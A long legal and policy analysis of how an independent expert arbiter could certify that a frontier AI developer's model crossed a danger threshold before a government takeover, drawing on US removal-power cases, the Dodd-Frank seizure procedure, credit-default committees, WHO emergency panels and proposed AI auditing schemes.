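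An AI arbiter has one distant precedent from that period. The Mint Act of 1792 required an annual test of the nation's gold and silver coins. If the metal fell too far below the legal standard, the testers certified this to the president, and the mint officers responsible automatically lost their posts. But the testers were mostly senior members of the administration, along with the chief justice, and Roberts wrote in *Slaughter* that the president could have removed any of them from that duty. The act therefore supports attaching an automatic legal consequence to a laboratory result, but not protecting the people who produce that result from removal.

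### A conventional commission, put to the test

ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, proposes in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* to take the government's testing institute out of the Commerce Department and turn it into a regulator modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The president would nominate commissioners for staggered terms, the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority. Developers would need a licence to train any model using more than 10²⁵ operations. An AI Security Board of experts, advised by a Scientific Advisory Group, would define the important thresholds and could order a dangerous model shut down.

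The plan puts no limit on dismissing commissioners. Gorsuch notes that the SEC's statute has no such limit either, but that everyone acted as though it did until *Slaughter*. A president now has little reason to keep up the custom. Staggered terms would not help much because, as Roberts explained in *Cook*, a term without protection from dismissal only limits how long an official can serve. Party-balance rules are also weak. The law allows one party at most three of the FTC's five seats, but after Trump fired both Democrats, the agency carried on with only Republicans and had two members left by the time of the ruling.

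Congress could add for-cause removal protection to ControlAI's plan, but a court would strike it down because a commission that licenses developers and enforces rules against them plainly exercises executive power. In earlier cases the Supreme Court has removed the invalid protection and left the agency's powers in place. If the Court did the same here, the president would control a licensing and shutdown power that Congress had meant for a neutral body, which could be worse than having no law. Gorsuch points out that Congress would probably need two-thirds of both houses to take that power back, since the president could veto the repeal.

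Congress could guard against this with a clause saying that the step-in power lapses if a court strikes down the arbiter's protection. Courts usually respect such clauses. But a president friendly with Aldgate could use the clause to get rid of the power altogether, by dismissing an arbiter and arguing in court that the protection was unconstitutional.

The AI Security Board's members might be better protected from dismissal than the commissioners if they counted as inferior officers. The Court has twice upheld limits on dismissing some inferior officers. But in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), a case about patent judges, it held that a superior in the executive branch must be able to review an inferior officer's decisions. If the board's shutdown orders were final, its members would probably be principal officers, whom the president can dismiss at will. If the commissioners could reverse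 the orders, a president could control the outcome by replacing the commissioners.

In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*, decided in June 2025, the Supreme Court considered the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of volunteer medical experts who grade screening tests and other preventive care. Insurers must cover whatever gets one of the top two grades at no charge to patients. Congress had written that the members should be independent and, as far as practicable, free of political pressure. The Court upheld the arrangement, but only because it read the law as letting the health secretary dismiss members at will and block their recommendations before they took effect. A panel that graded AI models could probably trigger legal duties on the same terms, which would leave Aldgate with very little protection from a hostile secretary.

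ControlAI's Scientific Advisory Group carries the least legal risk because it would only give advice. Congress might be able to protect such advisers from removal even inside the executive branch, although nobody knows how much influence they could have before a court decided that they were exercising executive power.

### The deficit finding that bound a president

The closest precedent for a technical finding that compels action is about the budget. In 1985 Congress set a maximum federal deficit for each year from 1986 to 1991, falling to zero, as the Supreme Court's *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) describes. The law enforced these limits in four steps:

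1. The White House budget office and the Congressional Budget Office estimated the coming year's deficit. If it was too high, they calculated the cuts needed in each programme.
2. They sent their figures to the comptroller general, who heads the office that audits federal spending for Congress. He reviewed them and reported his own conclusions to the president.
3. The president had to order the cuts in the comptroller general's report, without changing them.
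4. Congress had a short time to find other savings. If it did not, the order took effect.

If "deficit" were replaced with "capability", this would be a capability trigger whose arbiter makes a binding finding. The arbiter was also well insulated from the president, because the comptroller general serves for 15 years and only Congress can remove him, either by impeachment or by a joint resolution for one of several listed causes.

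The Court struck down the scheme because Congress had a role in removing the comptroller general. Defenders of the law argued that the comptroller general's task was close to mechanical. Chief Justice Warren Burger replied that the comptroller general had to interpret the statute and judge uncertain facts, using "his independent judgment and evaluations", as the Los Angeles Times' *Key Deficit-Law Provision Voided* reported at the time. The comptroller general then in effect gave the president an order. Burger regarded this as executing the law, and held that Congress may not keep the power to remove someone who does so.

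Seven of the nine justices voted against the scheme, two of them for different reasons from the other five. Justice Byron White dissented and thought the danger was imaginary. Congress had never removed a comptroller general, and a joint resolution to do so would need either the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Justice Harry Blackmun also dissented. He would have struck down the old removal rule instead and kept the new budget law.

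In 1987 Congress fixed the law by giving the final calculation to the White House budget director, whom the president can fire. The calculation still compelled action, but it no longer came from an independent official.

An AI arbiter's finding would be harder to defend as mechanical than a deficit forecast. Economists at least agree on what a deficit is, but a finding about Aldgate's model would depend on which tasks the testers chose and how they read the statute.

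After *Bowsher*, Congress could still have given the calculation to an independent commission whose members the president could remove only for cause. *Slaughter* rules that out. Quoting *Bowsher*, Roberts writes that interpreting a statute in order to carry it out is "the very essence" of executing the law. So if an official's finding obliges the government to act against a company, the president must be able to dismiss that official at will, and Congress must not be able to.

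### No seizure unless the panel certifies

Suppose Congress wrote a more modest rule, under which the commerce secretary could take over a developer only if a scientific panel first certified that the developer's model had crossed the threshold. The panel could prevent a takeover by withholding certification, but it could not order one, because the secretary could still decline to act.

The case for this rule starts from the fact that a president has no general power to seize companies. In 1952, after Harry Truman took over the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. A step-in power over AI developers would likewise exist only if Congress created it. Because Congress could refuse to create that power, it can arguably attach a condition to it.

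Judges have accepted laws of this kind, known as contingent legislation, for two centuries. In *Field v. Clark* (1892) the Court upheld a law under which tariffs on certain goods came into force once the president found that the exporting country was treating American products unfairly. In *J. W. Hampton v. United States* (1928) it upheld a law that let the president adjust tariffs only after an expert commission had investigated production costs, though he did not have to agree with the commission. *Currin v. Wallace* (1939) is the most useful case for an AI panel. The agriculture secretary could not require inspection at a tobacco market unless two-thirds of the growers who voted were in favour. The growers could block inspection but could not force the secretary to require it, and the Court treated their vote as a condition on the law's operation.

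The president's lawyers would answer that Congress can't attach whatever conditions it likes to the powers it grants. For decades it gave presidents powers on condition that either house could veto their use, and in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Court struck such vetoes down, even though Congress could have withheld the powers entirely. The lawyers would also quote *Slaughter*, in which Roberts described how early state governors could act only with a council's consent, and how the framers rejected that model because it made the executive weak. He cited Hamilton's warning against a leader who is subject to the "control and co-operation of others". A panel with a veto over the commerce secretary looks rather like a governor's council. The argument would be strongest in an emergency, when the president could say that scientists were stopping him from defending the country.

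The panel's defenders have a fair reply to both points. Congress kept the veto for itself in *Chadha*, but it would have no vote on the panel. And if the panel refused to certify, Aldgate would stay as it was, so the refusal would do nothing to a private party and might not count as executive power under *Slaughter*'s test. But *Bowsher* treated judging facts under a statute as executing the law, and a positive finding would expose Aldgate to a takeover. On balance, a court seems more likely to uphold the condition than to let Congress protect the panel's members from dismissal.

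The condition would still offer some protection if the president could dismiss the panel, because evading it would take more than a letter, which was all Lutnick needed in June 2026. The president would have to fire scientists publicly and find others willing to sign a false certificate, which would then be evidence in Aldgate's lawsuit.

### Putting the arbiter outside the executive branch

Congress could try to avoid *Slaughter* by placing the arbiter outside the president's authority, for example by attaching it to Congress, like the comptroller general's office. Roberts writes that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work, so this arbiter could test models, demand documents and publish findings. Its findings could not bind the executive branch, because *Bowsher* and *Chadha* prevent Congress from controlling how that branch uses its powers.

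A president may try to interfere even in the Library of Congress. In 2025 Trump tried to fire Shira Perlmutter, who runs its copyright office. The Supreme Court has let her stay in office during her lawsuit without deciding who is right. Congress would be wise to appoint the head of an AI office of this kind itself, so that no president could claim the power to dismiss the head because he had made the appointment.

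A private panel is another possibility. The main precedent against it is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), in which the Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and their miners set wages and hours for competitors. The Court objected that the law gave power to private people whose interests might conflict with those of the companies they regulated. A panel of scientists paid by Aldgate's rivals would have the same problem. But in 1940 the Court approved a revised coal law under which local boards of producers proposed prices and a government commission set them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it also upheld an arrangement in which a private company helps calculate what telephone firms owe to a public fund and the government makes the final decision.

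These cases allow a private panel to advise, but almost certainly not to order a takeover. Whether it could hold a veto depends on how far a court would extend *Currin*, where the tobacco growers were voting on rules for their own market. Calling the panel private might not make it private in law, because courts treat a body as part of the government if the government creates it for a public purpose and keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors.

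| What the finding does | Arbiter in the executive branch | Arbiter attached to Congress | Private arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Lawful, and Congress may be able to protect purely investigative members | Lawful, with the best protection from the president | Lawful |
| Is a necessary condition for action | Probably lawful, but the president can probably replace the members | Probably unlawful | Unsettled |
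| Compels action | Lawful if the president can dismiss the members | Unlawful under *Bowsher* | Almost certainly unlawful |

Federal judges can hold a key more safely than any of these bodies, because they serve for life and the president cannot remove them. Under the draft bill that Anthropic circulated, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before suspending a model. Congress could add a standing panel of scientists to advise the judge. *Humphrey's Executor* compared part of the FTC's work to that of a "master in chancery", an expert who helps a court with complicated facts, and *Slaughter* leaves room for bodies that help in this way without using executive power. But a court could do little about suppression, because judges can act only when someone brings them a case.

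### Quorums, supermajorities and procedures

The Congressional Research Service lists several other ways to limit a president's control of a commission. Congress could require a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or a supermajority vote. It could also prescribe procedures or require Senate confirmation for more appointments. None of these measures stops a president from dismissing anyone, but they can make a dismissal less useful.

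A supermajority rule constrains the president more if it requires a fixed number of votes rather than a fraction of the members in office. Suppose a five-member commission has three members from the president's party and two from the other. If a takeover needs the support of four-fifths of the members in office, the president can fire the two opponents and the remaining three can approve it unanimously. Under a rule requiring four votes, those three could not approve it until the Senate confirmed another member. The president could still nominate someone who nominally belongs to the other party but agrees with him, so the Senate would have to check for that.

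A rule of four votes makes suppression easier, though. A president who wanted to protect Aldgate could fire two members, nominate nobody, and leave the commission unable to make any findings. Trump's dismissal of Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025 left the National Labor Relations Board without a quorum for most of that year, so it could not decide cases. An AI law could address this by requiring four votes for a takeover but letting any two members, or the career staff if there were no members, send test results to Congress.

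Procedural requirements are probably the legally safest of these options, because the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general rules for how agencies make decisions. Congress could require an arbiter's report before any takeover, have the government publish it, and make the official who issues the determination answer it point by point. A court could then set aside a determination that ignored the evidence. The law should assign the determination to a cabinet secretary, because the main statute on reviewing agency decisions does not apply to the president, as the Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992).

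Senate confirmation works best when a different party from the president's controls the Senate. It prevents a president from installing an obvious loyalist but doesn't help the person he has just fired. All of these devices also cause delay, and the Congressional Research Service warns that they could leave an agency unable to act. That may be worth accepting for a permanent takeover, but it could be dangerous when a short pause is needed during a real emergency.

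### Britain and the European Union

British law has no equivalent of *Slaughter*, and Parliament can make an independent body's finding bind a minister. It has done this for company mergers that raise a question of public interest, such as the ownership of newspapers. The minister decides whether to allow the merger but must accept the Competition and Markets Authority's conclusion about whether it would harm competition. A British AI law could divide a takeover decision in the same way.

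Parliament can also undo such a rule at any time, and the government usually controls the House of Commons. In November 2023 the UK Supreme Court found that Rwanda was not a safe place to send asylum seekers. Five months later Parliament passed an act requiring officials to treat it as safe. Ministers can also act without new legislation. In January 2025 they pushed out the competition authority's chairman because they wanted more focus on economic growth, and temporarily replaced him with a former head of Amazon's British business.

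The European Union has a written limit on delegation, though it is less strict than America's. In *Meroni* (1958), its Court of Justice held that an EU executive body may delegate clearly defined powers but not broad policy choices. The court applied this rule fairly generously in 2014, when it let the EU's financial markets agency ban certain kinds of trading in an emergency because the law had set precise conditions. The EU could therefore probably give a technical agency binding power over a narrow question about an AI model, but it could not easily let the present scientific panel decide whether a takeover was worthwhile.

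EU law already makes the takeover of failing private banks depend on an independent finding. The European Central Bank, whose independence the EU's treaties guarantee, decides whether a large bank is failing or likely to fail. A separate board then draws up a plan, which the Commission must endorse before it can take effect. In June 2017 this process took one night for Banco Popular, a Spanish bank that the board sold to a competitor for one euro. To prevent a finding from being suppressed, the law lets the board make it if the central bank has been warned and does not act within three days.

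## Expert panels and industry-funded bodies outside the executive

A committee of banks and investment funds decides when a borrower has defaulted for the purposes of default insurance, and its decision can move billions of dollars. A panel of outside experts advises the World Health Organization (WHO) on whether an outbreak is a global emergency. No president appoints either body. Several recent proposals would assign AI testing to similar bodies, usually funded by the industry.

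### The committees that declare defaults

A credit default swap works like insurance on a loan. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if the borrower suffers a "credit event", such as missing a payment. Before 2009 each buyer and seller had to agree whether one had happened, so parties to identical contracts could reach different answers. The industry then set up Determinations Committees for five regions, and nearly everyone who trades these contracts agrees to accept their decisions.

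A full committee has 15 voting members. Ten are dealers, mostly large banks that qualify by how much they trade, and five are investment firms such as hedge funds. They decide as follows:

1. Someone in the market submits a question, with public evidence that a credit event has happened.
2. The members vote. Either answer needs 80%, which is 12 votes out of 15.
3. If neither answer gets 80%, three outside experts, usually lawyers, consider arguments from both sides.
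4. If more than 60% of the committee favoured one answer, all three experts must agree in order to reverse it. If the vote was closer, two of the three decide.

The outside review prevents four members from blocking a decision indefinitely. An AI panel with a supermajority rule would need a similar safeguard, because otherwise a leader who wanted to suppress a finding would only have to win over a few members.

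Members often hold the contracts they are voting on, and outsiders can't see their positions. On 1 March 2012 the European committee unanimously found that Greece's debt restructuring was not yet a credit event, and critics suspected the banks of avoiding a payout. Eight days later Greece forced unwilling bondholders to take losses, and the same committee unanimously declared a credit event. The contracts covered compulsory losses but not voluntary ones, so their wording explains both votes at least as well as self-interest does. The conflict of interest looked worse in Argentina's case in 2014, because the committee for the Americas included Elliott Management, the hedge fund whose lawsuit had blocked Argentina's payment to its other bondholders. The committee voted unanimously that Argentina had failed to pay, so Elliott didn't change the result, but it had voted on a default it helped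 to cause. A 2024 review by the law firm Linklaters recommended adding independent members.

These committees have survived such criticism partly because their members have opposing interests. Buyers of insurance want a default and sellers don't, and many firms are both at different times. A panel of AI developers would lack this balance, because nearly all of them would gain customers if the government put the invented developer Aldgate under supervision. The committees also publish how each member voted, and their definitions are much more precise than anything in AI. In June 2022 the European committee declared Russia in default over about $1.9 million of unpaid interest, an amount that anyone could check.

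### The WHO's emergency committee

When an outbreak looks serious, the WHO's director-general picks an emergency committee from a roster of experts, including at least one nominated by the affected country. The committee advises on whether to declare an international emergency, but the director-general decides. The director-general can then issue recommendations on matters such as travel, though countries don't have to follow them.

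The committee on the new coronavirus met on 22 and 23 January 2020, when the WHO knew of 581 confirmed cases, and split almost evenly on whether to declare an emergency. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare one. When the committee met again a week later, nearly all its members were in favour, so he declared an emergency on 30 January, when there were 7,818 confirmed cases. An international inquiry led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria at the first meeting. It also found that many governments did little for weeks after the declaration, so an earlier one might not have changed much.

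The committee had relied heavily on information from China, much as an AI panel might rely on a developer. It also had to answer yes or no, though some members wanted an intermediate level of alert. An AI law could provide an intermediate option by letting an unsure panel require more tests or a short pause.

In July 2022, mpox, a viral disease, was spreading in more than 70 countries. The World Health Organization's expert committee was divided, with nine members against declaring an emergency and six in favour. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one on 23 July. It was the first time a director-general had done so without the committee's support, and he gave his reasons in public.

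Letting a minister depart from the panel's advice is useful when the experts hesitate, but the minister could also use that power to make a false declaration. The risk is tolerable at the WHO because its declaration mostly leads to advice. An AI law might let the minister order a brief pause against the panel's view, but not a takeover. The panel should also have standing members, because a minister who chose a new panel for each case could pick people who already shared the minister's view of Aldgate.

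### Three proposals for AI

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator. The FRONTIER Act would instead license private auditors. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would let developers choose a private overseer and receive protection from some lawsuits in return.

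| | Hassabis's standards body | FRONTIER Act auditors | Ball's private overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Mostly from the industry | The developer hires its auditor | Not fixed; the overseers would compete partly on cost |
| Appointments | The board includes independent experts and open-source representatives, but the plan doesn't say who picks them | The developer chooses from auditors that the Commerce Department has licensed | The developer chooses from bodies that the government has authorised |
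| Access to models | Voluntary at first, up to 30 days before release | Compulsory, and covers models used only inside the company | A condition of joining, and joining is voluntary |
| Who can end it | Not stated | Commerce can revoke an auditor's licence | The government authorises and oversees the bodies; developers need not join |
| Effect of a finding | Could eventually block release in the US | The commerce secretary must consider an emergency order | The developer gains protection from some lawsuits |

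None of the three would make an outside finding a condition of using a step-in power.

### A FINRA for AI

Hassabis published his plan in July 2026, when he was chief executive of Google DeepMind. He gave up running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The standards body he proposed would test leading models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. At first it would write the tests in consultation with developers. Later it would write its own tests and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the process had been shown to work, a model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the United States.

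The test would control only product releases, so Aldgate could fail it and still own its model and run its business. If Congress later attached a takeover power to the same test, the body would have goal independence as well as instrument independence, because it would also choose the level that counts as "frontier". Congress itself would need to write the threshold for a takeover.

FINRA suggests how independent such a body might be. It is funded by fees and fines from brokers, and its board must have more public than industry members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules, can reverse its penalties and can withdraw its registration. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Since *Slaughter*, a president can dismiss the SEC's commissioners at will, which gives him indirect influence over FINRA.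 But changing a finding that way would be slower and more visible than calling CAISI, because he would first have to replace the commissioners, who would then have to overrule FINRA on the record.

Nguyen and colleagues recount that the White House considered the idea in July, in a proposal based on FINRA that involved Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the plan for federal oversight stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now reportedly intend to launch a body without government oversight by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and certify outside auditors, but nobody has explained how it would enforce those standards. The body would be safe from dissolution by a president, though presumably not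 by its own members, and without a law its findings would bind only companies that had agreed to accept them.

The founders' smaller competitors have reason to worry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer, has accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier from his tests, which answers part of this complaint. But he would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories, which could agree on one that suited them.

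Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would rather give the final decision to a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) reports that he went further in a later essay. Above certain capability thresholds, he would let the authorities stop training or release when adequate safeguards are missing, even if they had identified no immediate threat. This would make it easier for officials to act in time but also to act on a pretext, since they would only have to call Aldgate's safeguards inadequate. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls.

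### Licensed auditors in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require every "very large" developer to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". A developer counts as very large if, over three years, it has earned more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the number of such companies at roughly five. Smaller developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI would need only a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own safety plans.

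The licensed auditor would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first. If the auditor concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary.

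The secretary could then choose not to act. He could also suspend a model that no auditor had complained about, since the bill authorizes only him to make the finding. He would have to consult his under secretary but would not need her agreement.

It would still make suppression harder. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the auditors' reports and referrals, and some would probably belong to the party opposing the president. A president friendly to Aldgate could not easily keep an alarming referral inside his administration. If the president were hostile to Aldgate, the company could use a clean report as evidence at its hearing, where the secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order.

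A hostile administration could respond by targeting the auditor. The under secretary, whom the secretary appoints, must revoke a licence if she finds that new technology has made the auditor's methods obsolete. AI changes so fast that she could argue this about almost any auditor. She must also revoke the licence, with some exceptions, if models that the auditor approved turn out not to be safe enough. Expert panels would advise her on revocations, but she could ignore them. She could also order a new assessment at any time to "validate" the last one, and keep ordering them until one went against Aldgate.

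The bill has one strong protection against the kind of order that took Anthropic's models offline in June. Its emergency procedure would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other action taken on that ground. But the commerce secretary's letter in June cited possible diversion to foreign military intelligence, and government lawyers could argue this is a different ground. Congress could close the gap by applying the same procedure to any order that in practice takes a model off the market.

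### Certificates in return for legal protection

Ball's overseers would check whether developers met a high standard of care. Those that did would receive protection from tort lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball wants several overseers so that they can compete on methods as well as cost. He says the plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, in which developers would choose the most lenient overseer.

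This is a poor basis for a takeover, because a developer that expected a bad finding could decline to take part. It does protect against false declaration, because if an overseer turned against Aldgate for political reasons, Aldgate could presumably switch to another overseer or go without the certificate, and would lose only its legal protection.

Ball also doubts that a single model is the right thing to regulate. Developers update their models' weights almost weekly, and future systems may learn continuously. He therefore favors oversight of the whole company, including its research practices and internal models. With such frequent updates, a capability finding about Aldgate's model in March may not apply to the version running in April. A company-wide test would avoid that problem but would give a hostile government many more grounds for objection. A law could keep the test narrow and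 make each finding expire after a few months unless someone repeats the test.

Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the paper, supports the FRONTIER Act. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with which he was also affiliated, argues that competition under the bill would attract talented auditors and give each one a public track record. The foundation traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which governments set goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them.

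### Who pays the testers

Competition among auditors does not help if they compete to please the companies that hire them. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded AI testing with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies and banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their bonds. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

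Credit ratings had legal consequences, much as an AI finding might. Many financial rules let banks hold less capital against highly rated bonds, or barred certain funds from buying any others. A private company's opinion therefore determined what its customers could sell and to whom. In 2010 Congress told regulators to stop relying on ratings in such rules.

The rating agencies' mistakes mostly favored the companies paying them. An auditor paid by Aldgate would have the same incentive to miss dangerous abilities, especially with only about five large customers in the market, and this would lead to suppression. Funding from Aldgate's rivals would create the opposite danger, because they could gain from a false declaration. A common fund from the whole industry would reduce both problems but might still bias the body against newcomers. FINRA's board has a majority of public members, which helps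 with this, though Nguyen and colleagues note a concern that such members can develop their own conflicts of interest over time.

Their main answer is to separate testing from the writing of standards, and to fund the writing only with non-industry money. AI companies would fund shared testing equipment, open to any tester, through an engineering group such as MLCommons. Public-interest institutions would do the testing. For example, the research organisation RAND might handle security while the Center for Democracy & Technology looked at civil rights. A company could not pay testers for an easier pass mark, because they would not set it. Testers would still make choices that affect the result, such as how to score cheating, unless the standard settled those choices.

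Non-industry money is hard to find. Government money gives politicians a way to punish the body, and many of the private donors interested in AI made their fortunes in technology. The best compromise may be a fee that AI companies must pay by law, like the one American nuclear companies pay their regulator. Companies could not withhold the fee over a finding they disliked, and Congress could cut it off only by changing the law.

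Developers can also retaliate by withholding access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features standard in older industries, such as independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. The multi-year agreements that Nguyen and colleagues propose, which tie funding to access, would protect a tester for a while, but the pressure would return as renewal approached. A legal right of access, as in the FRONTIER Act, would avoid this problem because it does not expire.

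Another option is to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign rating agencies to certain bonds, but the final law only ordered a study, and the SEC never adopted the plan. Assignment might be easier for AI, because a public body could assign auditors to five developers by lot. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the White House accord's signatories agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Nobody has yet barred them from choosing those auditors themselves.

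Testers, like staff at a nuclear regulator, may hope to work for the companies they judge, and one who hopes to join a rival of Aldgate may be too hard on Aldgate. Nguyen and colleagues want stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules so that testing becomes a profession rather than a step towards a job at a developer. This would be expensive because the companies pay far more than a public institution can.

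### Clearances as a means of control

A panel with no industry money and no presidential appointees can still need the government's permission to read the evidence. The executive branch decides which facts are secret and who may see them, and in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court told judges to be reluctant to interfere in clearance decisions unless Congress has said otherwise. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a body with early access to every leading model would be a major target for spies.

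A president can use this power against technical experts who displease him. In 2020 Donald Trump fired Christopher Krebs, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, after he contradicted claims that the election had been rigged. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to revoke Krebs's clearance and to suspend the clearances of people at his employer, the security company SentinelOne. Krebs resigned from the company within days. A scientist on an AI panel might therefore worry about colleagues' jobs as well as his own. Courts sometimes intervene, and in December 2025 a federal judge blocked the administration from revoking whistleblower lawyer Mark Zaid's clearance while his case continued. But a court order can take months, and the panel may have only days to decide about Aldgate.

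Officials could also leave the panel in place and control what information it receives. They might show it an intelligence report that Aldgate's model had helped foreign hackers, but withhold a second report attributing that help to a different model. They could also delay security clearances for new members, or classify the panel's finding so that nobody outside the government learned of it.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend defining the limits of classification before the first secret finding, because national-security labels otherwise tend to spread. The public would get an unclassified rating, the developer would get confidential findings about its own model, and only the most dangerous details would be classified. A small group of cleared intelligence staff could tell the testers about current threats, but the government would not write the tests.

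A law could protect the panel more firmly by guaranteeing that it may always publish whether a model is above or below the threshold, and by giving officials a fixed time to decide on each member's clearance. Under *Egan*, Congress could also let a judge review clearance refusals. The law could forbid the minister to rely on any evidence that the panel had not seen. The best protection would be to base the finding on tests that need no government secrets. Scientists don't need an intelligence report to check whether Aldgate's model takes control of the standard test network often enough to cross the threshold.

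The panel's members would still need permission to access the model. Nguyen and colleagues want seats for allied governments so that other countries will trust the results. An export order like the one in June, which barred all foreign nationals, would exclude those members and perhaps the best researchers at some American universities. The law would have to exempt the panel from such orders.

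## Requiring several independent approvals

A leader could fire, defund or mislead a single arbiter, but would find it harder to do this to several bodies that must all agree before anyone can use a step-in power. American law already has a procedure like this for taking over private companies. Congress created it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers spread panic through the financial system.

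### Seizing a failing financial firm

The procedure lets the treasury secretary put the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and winds up failed banks, in charge of a failing financial company. The U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination* and the neighbouring section on court review set out these steps:

1. The Federal Reserve Board and the FDIC's board each vote on whether to recommend a seizure, on their own initiative or at the secretary's request. Each needs two-thirds of the members then serving. They must explain in writing why neither a private rescue nor ordinary bankruptcy would do.
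2. The treasury secretary consults the president and decides whether seven conditions hold. For example, the company must be in default or close to it, and its failure must threaten the country's financial stability.
3. The secretary informs the company. If its directors consent, the FDIC takes over. If they refuse, the secretary petitions a federal court in Washington in secret.
4. The judge hears both sides in private and has 24 hours to rule. If the judge misses the deadline, the secretary wins automatically.
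5. The FDIC runs the company for up to three years, with limited extensions. The secretary must notify the leaders of both parties in Congress within 24 hours of the takeover, and the comptroller general reviews the decision afterwards.

The judge's approval is by far the weakest check. According to the U.S. Code, the judge can review only whether the secretary was "arbitrary and capricious" in finding that the company was failing and that it was a financial company, not whether its collapse would have hurt the economy. The secretary can immediately amend and refile a rejected petition. The company can appeal if the petition is granted, but no court may suspend the takeover during the appeal.

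The process is fast and secret because a rumour of seizure could make a financial firm's lenders withdraw their money within hours, so anyone who recklessly reveals the petition risks five years in prison. Such a rumour would not usually make an AI developer collapse, although an employee might copy the model's weights. A law on AI could therefore give the judge more time and make the case public.

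The definition of a financial company is worth copying. A company qualifies only if at least 85% of its own revenue comes from financial activities, unless it owns a bank or is already supervised by the Federal Reserve. An official could not easily stretch this definition to cover a newspaper, and a judge can check it in a day.

The consent rule is more dangerous because a company whose directors agree to the takeover never gets a hearing and cannot appeal. Anthropic's promises to the government in June 2026 show how much a company may concede while officials delay its main product. An AI law should keep the judge involved even if the company consents.

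The procedure also does little to prevent suppression. The Federal Reserve, the FDIC or the secretary can each block a seizure by refusing to approve it, and the duties to report to Congress begin only once the FDIC has taken over, so a refusal can leave no public record.

### The approvals of March 2023

No treasury secretary appears to have used this procedure yet, but a similar one for insured banks was severely tested in March 2023. State regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March and Signature Bank two days later. The FDIC normally has to deal with a failed bank in the cheapest way, so customers can lose deposits above the insured limit of $250,000. About 88% of the deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were above that limit or otherwise uninsured. To protect all the deposits, the government needed an exception, which requires the same two-thirds votes and a decision by the treasury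 secretary after consulting the president, but not a judge's approval.

The approvals took one afternoon, Sunday 12 March, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2023). The Federal Reserve Board met at 1:30 p.m. and the FDIC's board at 5 p.m., and both voted unanimously. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen approved the exception at 5:56 p.m., and the agencies announced it 19 minutes later. Their joint statement listed each approval and mentioned the consultation with the president (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Treasury, Fed, and FDIC Issue Joint Statement*, 2023).

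These votes were separate, but the voters had much of the same evidence. Staff at the Federal Reserve and the FDIC had exchanged drafts all weekend. GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) adds that FDIC lawyers sent their material to Treasury staff before the FDIC's board met, and revised it where appropriate. Three hours before the first vote, Yellen had said on television that she was working with the regulators on a policy for depositors. The Treasury did some of its own checking, using the banks' public filings from December and conversations with investors.

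Cooperating made sense because the banks were due to open on Monday morning. But three agencies that work from shared drafts can easily make the same mistake. GAO concluded that the decision probably helped calm the banking system, but it could not separate the effect from that of an emergency lending programme announced the same evening.

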